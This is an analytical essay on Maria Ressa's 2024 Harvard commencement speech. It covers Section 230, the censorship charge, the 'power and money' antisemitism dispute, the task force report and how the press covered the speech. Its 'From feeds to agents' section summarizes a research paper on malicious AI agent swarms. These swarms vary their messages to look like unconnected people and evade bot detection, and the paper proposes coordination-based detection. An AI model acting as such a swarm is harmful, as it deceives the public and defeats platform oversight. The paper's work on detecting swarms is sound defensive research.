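Ressa's one legislative demand was that the United States "reform or revoke" Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post, and it separately protects services that remove material in good faith. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its boards. A service that moderated nothing had escaped a similar claim four years earlier, so before Section 230 it was legally safest for services not to moderate.

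Revoking it could bring that choice back. Platforms might stop moderating or, more likely, delete anything that could lead to a lawsuit. Revoking it would also do less about disinformation than Ressa implied, because the First Amendment protects most false political statements and a plaintiff would still have to prove a recognised wrong such as libel. It is an odd remedy for Ressa, whose own remaining conviction is for cyber libel. A businessman who disliked a Rappler investigation could threaten to sue Facebook for carrying a reader's post about it, and Facebook would have little reason to defend the post.

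Reform could suit her argument much better. Congress could keep Section 230's protection for hosting posts and remove it for recommending them, the practice she blames for the damage. Courts have disagreed about whether the section covers recommendations at all. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that it covered Facebook's, and the Supreme Court did not decide the question when it came up in 2023. In August 2024, three months after the speech, an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and that the section did not protect them. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok showed her a "blackout challenge" video.

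Ressa's demand was less radical than it may have sounded. The day before she spoke, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a bipartisan proposal to end Section 230 by the end of 2025, which did not pass. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of senators led by Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed a bill to repeal it two years after enactment, so even immediate passage would have left the protection in place through 2026.

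Lawsuits over platform design have meanwhile achieved more than Congress has. Folha de S.Paulo's *Ganhadora do Nobel da Paz pede leis para limitar avanço* (2026) reports that Ressa welcomed the American cases that led Meta to agree to pay up to $18 billion over the next decade and to strictly limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. That settlement is much closer to what she wanted than revocation would be, because it concerns how the products work.

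Section 230 probably does not cover most of what a chatbot writes. It protects online services from liability for information from "another" provider, and it counts anyone who helped create the information, even in part, as a provider. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have both said it was not meant for generative AI. Whether it applies is less clear when a chatbot only quotes a web page. When a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, the company based its defense on free speech rather than Section 230. A judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. So Ressa may not need the law changed for chatbots, the newest technology in her speech.

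### The charge of censorship

Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, accused Ressa in *Nobel Laureate Maria Ressa Calls on Harvard Graduate to Support Censorship* of wanting government and corporations to limit what people see online. He admired her resistance to Duterte, which made the speech more alarming to him. He also mocked the idea that Russian trolls had mattered in 2016, comparing their work to jumping up and down on a falling locomotive. Research on Twitter exposure mostly supports his view of the trolls.

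He misread Ressa's main point. In the speech, "stop the impunity" follows directly from her mention of Section 230 and refers to companies, but he took it as an attack on people who speak freely. Her remark that graduates would get less news was about traffic to news sites. She did not say that removing opposing views would prevent this, and she named no opinion that she wanted banned.

A better objection than Turley's is that revoking Section 230 might well suppress speech without banning any of it, by making it expensive for platforms to carry. Ressa did not mention this risk.

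In September 2026, in a Reuters interview that Folha de S.Paulo carried in Portuguese, she said that asking for regulation was a matter of public safety, not free speech. This is her clearest reply to criticism like Turley's, though she was not answering him. She also told Reuters that companies should remove addictive features for adults as well as teenagers. The safety argument works for that demand, because a rule against such features need not favour any opinion. It works badly for disinformation, because someone has to decide what is false, and governments that jail journalists also talk about public safety, as Ressa knows well.

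### From feeds to agents

Ressa treats the problem more carefully in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), a paper she wrote with 21 others. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older bots could be detected because they posted the same thing at the same time, but a swarm could look like unconnected people who happen to agree.

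In the 2025 version, Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms look for suspicious coordination and leave the content of posts alone, so that nobody has to decide what is true. They warn that governments could use badly written rules against platforms they dislike, and that detectors may struggle to tell a swarm from a real protest movement. Their proposal is a far better answer to Turley than the appeal to public safety.

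The paper is also more cautious than the speech about the past. It accepts that the Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect. It argues that human-run operations were too slow and costly, and that AI could remove those limits. Its predictions are conditional, and it says that public scepticism and a return to trusted news outlets might reduce the harm. The campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 fell well short of a swarm because people still ran them.

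In September 2025, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI, at the United Nations (Newser, *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI*). By April 2026 she was co-chair of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, whose task is to assess how AI is changing societies (UN News, 2026).

In the September interview she described three waves of AI. The first, social media, captured people's attention, polarised societies and isolated individuals. The second, chatbots, exploited the need for intimacy. The third consists of agents, systems that act on a person's behalf, and she said it threatens human agency. She had already described the first two waves in 2023, so only the third was new. Agents also change the problem, because someone who hands a decision to an agent can lose control of it without believing anything false, and more accurate information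 would not prevent that.

Her proposals had also become more concrete. Besides company liability, she called for public-interest groups to build communication platforms outside the control of big technology companies, much as cities build parks. Rappler had launched one in 2023, an app called Rappler Communities. It runs on the open-source Matrix protocol and lets readers talk to the newsroom and to one another. She did not mention the app at Harvard.

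## The dispute over "power and money" and how the press reported it

Many Americans who read about the speech learned little about platforms or AI, because the reports they saw were about one sentence. In it, Ressa said that people had called her antisemitic, and she blamed "power and money" for it. Some listeners, including a rabbi on the stage, heard this as an old slander about Jews. Critics had first accused her of antisemitism almost three weeks before the ceremony, and a year after it, people were still arguing about what she meant by the sentence.

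### The encampment and the 13 seniors

Pro-Palestinian students put up tents in Harvard Yard on 24 April 2024, two days after Harvard College suspended the Palestine Solidarity Committee, an undergraduate group. About 60 students took part, according to Harvard Magazine's *Close Call* (2024). They wanted Harvard to sell investments connected with Israel's military operations in Gaza. Garber, the interim president, declined to negotiate, and on 10 May the university began placing participants on involuntary leave. The students packed up on 14 May, after Garber agreed to further talks.

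Police made no arrests, but the camp frightened some Jewish students. A task force that Garber had set up in January 2024 collected their accounts in Harvard University's *Final Report* (2025). Some said people had followed and verbally harassed them near the tents. On 12 May, a drawing appeared in the camp, showing Garber, who is Jewish, as a devil with horns and a tail.

Harvard College then suspended five students and put about 20 on probation. Thirteen of these students were seniors, who could not graduate because they were no longer in good standing. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted on 20 May to give them their degrees anyway, at a meeting that 115 of its 888 eligible members attended. Two days later, on the eve of Commencement, the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body, overruled the faculty. It eventually gave diplomas to 11 of the 13.

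### The editorial about Gaza

Ressa's selection in March seemed mostly uncontroversial until 3 May, when the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published *Harvard Commencement Speaker Published Editorial Likening Israel to Hitler*. The article was about a Filipino-language editorial from November 2023 in which Rappler called for a ceasefire in Gaza and said it was ironic that a people who had suffered genocide under Hitler were now denying the Palestinians a homeland. The site also objected to a letter Ressa had signed in January that accused Israel of killing journalists in Gaza and apparently targeting some of them.

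Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman and Harvard graduate who had led the questioning of university presidents about antisemitism, shared the article the same day and wrote, "Harvard chose an antisemitic commencement speaker." Bill Ackman, a billionaire who had led a revolt of large Harvard donors, also called Ressa antisemitic that day, according to a 2025 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

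Ressa denied the charge to Time, asking when it had become antisemitic to call for a ceasefire or an end to the killing of journalists. She said others were now calling her a Zionist. Glenda Gloria, Rappler's executive editor, said the Free Beacon had misrepresented the editorial and that Stefanik "should get an accurate translation".

The Free Beacon commissioned a second translation from Anna Katarina Rodriguez, a former executive director of the Philippine government's Commission on Filipino Language. Her version of the sentence about Hitler agrees in substance with the first, so Rappler was wrong to suggest that the problem lay in the translation. Rappler's complaint about misrepresentation was stronger. *Here is the Editorial Published by Harvard's 2024 Commencement Speaker, Maria Ressa* (Washington Free Beacon, 2024), which contains Rodriguez's translation, includes a passage on Hamas's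 "ruthless shooting of civilians" and a demand for the immediate release of civilian hostages, neither of which the first article mentioned.

The headline also went further than the sentence it relied on. That sentence cast the descendants of Hitler's victims as oppressors, a comparison many Jews find deeply offensive, but it accused Israel of denying a people a homeland, not of the genocide for which Hitler is infamous. Another line the Free Beacon quoted, which described Israel's actions as "about to reach genocide", comes closer to supporting the headline.

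### The ceremony and the rabbi

Two student speakers went off script on 23 May to defend the 13 seniors. Shruthi Kumar, who gave the senior English address, said that students and faculty had spoken, then asked, "Harvard, do you hear us?" Robert Clinton IV, speaking for the graduate schools, said it was "not very good" to announce the day before Commencement that 13 people would not graduate. When Garber began conferring degrees, hundreds of students walked out chanting "Let them walk!" The Deccan Herald (2024) reported that they held a "people's commencement" in a nearby Methodist church, where they told stories of people killed in Gaza and hung long lists of the dead from the balconies.

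Early in her address to those who stayed, Ressa said that accepting Harvard's invitation had got her "called antisemitic by power and money, because they want power and money". She added that "the other side" was already attacking her for appearing on stage with Hillary Clinton, who had criticized pro-Palestinian protesters.

Hirschy Zarchi, the rabbi who leads the Jewish centre Harvard Chabad, went over to Ressa during the closing prayer. He wanted her to return to the microphone and explain. Then he walked off the stage.

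Accounts of Zarchi's exchange with Ressa differ, including his own. He told the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, that he could not properly hear her answer over the prayer (Shah, 2024, *Rabbi Zarchi Confronted Maria Ressa, Walked Off Stage*). In The Forward's *Why a Harvard rabbi walked off the stage at commencement* (2024), he said she "was responding and trying to excuse it" until someone nearby said this was not the time. Ressa wrote on X that she had clarified the remark to him but was "not sure he heard".

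The Washington Times reported that Ressa declined to clarify her words, and JNS's *Harvard rabbi challenges ‘power and money’ commencement speech* reported that she refused. Both were misleading, because she did answer Zarchi, though not in public. Taking the microphone would have meant interrupting a chaplain's prayer, so her hesitation is easy to understand. But she missed a chance to follow the advice she had just given the graduates, to be the first to lower their defences.

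Zarchi also objected that Ressa had put Gaza on a list of places where genocide was happening. Her sentence is ambiguous, because it begins with people dying "from genocide in Myanmar" and continues "to Ukraine, Sudan, Haiti, Armenia, Gaza". The inclusion of Haiti suggests she was listing places where people were dying violently, whether or not it was legally genocide. His complaint about what she left out was stronger, because she named Gaza twice and never mentioned Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 or the hostages.

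### What changed between the two versions

According to The College Fix (2024), Rabbi David Wolpe of Harvard Divinity School said the disputed remark was not in the planned speech. He was right about the sentence, but the planned speech did include the phrase "power and money", next to the word "antisemitic". The disputed passages compare as follows.

| Subject | Ressa's prepared text | Ressa's delivered speech |
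|---|---|---|
| The charge of antisemitism | One of six labels from social media, "exploited and used by power and money for power and money"; the next is "Anti Palestine" | "Power and money" called her antisemitic; "the other side" attacked her over Hillary Clinton |
| The student speakers | Not mentioned | "I loved the speeches of the students today. They were incredible." |
| A question to protesters in keffiyehs | Had they put themselves in the place of a student in a yarmulke "just wanting to walk to class"? | Left out |
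| Administrators | "Like deer in headlights" | They and the students face a danger from technology |
| Protest in general | Healthy; should be neither violent nor silenced | The same |

Ressa often uses the phrase "power and money". In her Nobel lecture, which Harvard Magazine quoted when it announced her selection, she called social media "a deadly game for power and money". At Harvard, shortly before the disputed sentence, she said that "power and money" had exploited the platforms in the Philippines. Neither remark concerned Jews, which is the best evidence that she did not have them in mind a minute later.

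The revision still made the phrase riskier. In the prepared text, she attributed every smear to "power and money", including the claims that she was a communist and that she was against Palestine. In the delivered speech, she used the phrase only for the people who called her antisemitic, and said nothing about what motivated the other side. She also added "they", which assigned the motive to a group of people instead of a vague force. Her critics could have emphasized these changes more than they did.

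Dropping the question about the yarmulke also had a drawback. The question was the only point in either version where she asked the audience to imagine being a Jewish student at Harvard that spring. Without it, a Jewish listener who was already uneasy heard her praise speakers who had defended the protesters and heard nothing to balance that praise. She has not explained the cut. One possible reason is that many of the protesters she wanted to question had just left for the church.

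Ressa may not have improvised the sentence, although the task force called it "off-the-cuff". She must have added her praise for the student speakers late, since she was responding to what they had said. But the delivered speech also has different lessons, a corrected statistic and a new passage about Elon Musk, which probably came from a later draft. If the sentence was in that draft, she had time to notice how it sounded.

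### Whom she meant

Ressa explained the phrase in three slightly different ways within two days. According to Shah, Ressa said on X that it referred to Stefanik. She told Avraham Berkowitz, a rabbi who had publicly asked her to explain, that it "referred to Big Tech and the attacks by politicians and business". On 25 May she wrote on X that "they" meant Big Tech, that people had misinterpreted her words or taken them out of context, and that "if my words caused offense, I apologize".

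These answers are compatible, since Stefanik is a politician and her accusation spread on X, but they don't fit the sentence equally well. A politician, a news site and an investor made the charge of antisemitism, while platforms carried it, so Stefanik is the most natural target and Big Tech the least. However, Ressa had already made the connection with technology before the speech, telling Time in early May that social media was distributing such lies about her "with impunity".

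The strongest criticism applies regardless of whom Ressa meant. The Harvard Jewish Alumni Association said that the idea that Jews care only about money and power is a common antisemitic trope, "whether we're talking about actual Jews or people/orgs aligned with Jews". On this view, it doesn't matter that Stefanik is Catholic, because if a speaker says that shadowy people complain about antisemitism out of greed, the audience will assume she means Jews. Berkowitz accepted that Ressa might not have been aiming at Jews, but told her, "you knew that your words would easily be misconstrued". Even Zarchi allowed that some people could find her words ambiguous.

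The Common Dreams essay makes the best case for Ressa. She never said that her attackers were Jews, and she complained about both sides. Ackman is rich and powerful and had called her antisemitic, so she was entitled to describe him that way. The task force's own report discusses how he and at least two other wealthy donors used promised gifts to pressure Harvard.

Ackman is rich, but Ressa offered no evidence for her claim that he accused her of antisemitism because he wanted money. Because he is Jewish, that claim also comes uncomfortably close to the trope. Ressa almost certainly did not mean Jews, but Berkowitz was right that she should have seen the problem.

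He had asked her for a clarification and an apology for careless language. She gave him a clarification and a conditional apology. Three days later, Stefanik still called her a "known antisemite" who had "spewed antisemitic rhetoric", as JNS's *Stefanik* (2024) reported. According to Rappler's newsletter, critics on the opposite side also attacked Ressa for supposedly failing to condemn genocide in Gaza. The newsletter quoted her appeal on X to "step away from anger & fear" but did not mention an apology.

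### The task force report

The dispute resumed on 29 April 2025, when the task force published its 311-page report. The introduction uses two events at Harvard to illustrate how easily "anti-Zionism" becomes effectively antisemitic. One was Ressa's speech. In the other, pro-Palestinian students and staff shared a cartoon of a hand, marked with a Jewish star, holding a noose around the heads of a Black man and an Arab man.

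The members wrote that they understood why she had found the attacks on her unfair, but did not know why she would "ad-lib seemingly antisemitic remarks against her Jewish critics". They speculated that standing near visible opposition to Israelis might make it easier to slip into hostility towards Jews, and that offending Jews may have seemed to carry no consequences in front of that audience.

Nothing in her speech supports the words "her Jewish critics". The only critic she is known to have named is Stefanik. The introduction leaves out her explanation, which appears about a hundred pages later along with her apology, so anyone who reads only the opening will think she never gave one. It also says she added praise for "the student protestors", but the praise she added was for the student speakers, as the later chapter says. Her defence of protest was already in the prepared text.

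The later chapter is much fairer. It prints the old and new passages together, so readers can see that "power and money" appeared in both, although the members do not mention this. The members were also right that Ressa had removed conciliatory material. Besides the question about the yarmulke, she cut the golden rule and a line saying that the only side to take in a war is peace.

A Common Dreams essay called this treatment of the speech "strikingly tendentious and misleading", which is a reasonable description of the introduction. But the essay also said the prepared text probably contained a matching challenge to pro-Israel protesters, which it did not. Ressa asked generally whether there had been better ways to handle the protests "on all sides", but she put her pointed questions only to the students in keffiyehs.

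### One speech in the news

Many newsrooms reported the walkout first, as AP did in *Group of graduates walk out of Harvard commencement chanting ‘Free, free Palestine’* (2024). Reports about Ressa herself differed sharply. Fox News opened with Zarchi's demand that she explain herself. The Crimson's main story, which very probably survives as a copy on the site of the speakers' bureau WWSG, opened with her warning about fascism and Big Tech. After the speech, the Washington Free Beacon published *Harvard Graduation Marred by Anti-Semitism Controversy*, whose subheading stated as fact that she had used an antisemitic trope.

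| Outlet | Headline or opening | Coverage of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Gazette | "Choose bravely, Ressa tells Harvard grads" | A main theme; nothing on the dispute |
| Crimson main story, from WWSG | Fascism due to Big Tech | Some, but less than on the dispute |
| Rappler | The "battle-tested" class | Substantial, alongside the protests; Zarchi not mentioned |
| ABS-CBN, by Tagala | "The fascists are coming" | Social media and Section 230; nothing on the dispute |
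| Fox News | Zarchi's demand | Almost none |
| The Washington Times | Jews feeling unwelcome; Zarchi's exit | Only in her explanation of the phrase |
| Washington Free Beacon | "Marred by Anti-Semitism Controversy" | None |
| JNS | Her statement that she did not mean Jews | Only in that statement |

Philippine outlets treated the address as a warning from a famous compatriot, as did Uson (2024) in *Maria Ressa stresses importance of fighting for truth in Harvard speech*. Conservative American outlets treated it as another episode in Harvard's trouble with antisemitism. The Jewish press was less uniform. JNS put Ressa's explanation in its first sentence, and JTA's *Harvard commencement roiled by student walkouts, confrontation involving Chabad rabbi* reported that right-wing media and lawmakers had tried to portray her as antisemitic before she spoke.

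Small cuts to quotations shaped the coverage as much as the headlines did. Rappler, Ressa's own publication, ended the disputed quotation at "By power and money" and left out the half about what "they" want. Fox News kept that half but left out the next sentence, in which she said the other side was attacking her too. Jewish Insider (2024) wrote that she had supported the student protests and quoted her as saying that protests "shouldn't be silenced", but left out her warning, two sentences earlier, that "they shouldn't be violent". The College Fix made the same cut but marked the omission.

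Some errors came from the prepared text. The line the Gazette took from it was harmless, but the Crimson's mistake mattered more. Shah wrote that Ressa had encouraged graduates to follow the "golden rule", which is not in the transcript. In the prepared text, that lesson had contained her question about the student in the yarmulke, so the Crimson credited her with part of the conciliatory message that the task force later faulted her for removing.

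Ressa blames algorithms for splitting the public into groups that no longer share the same facts. Algorithms may well have determined who saw which of these articles, but reporters and editors chose the openings and trimmed the quotations.

Ressa's fame and the accusation she already faced probably contributed as much to the press coverage as her wording did. Two days before she spoke, Sunn M'Cheaux, who teaches the Gullah language at Harvard, used the phrase "Zionist overlords" in an address to a celebration for Black graduates. The phrase was far more explicit than anything Ressa said, but the task force found that it attracted virtually no media attention.
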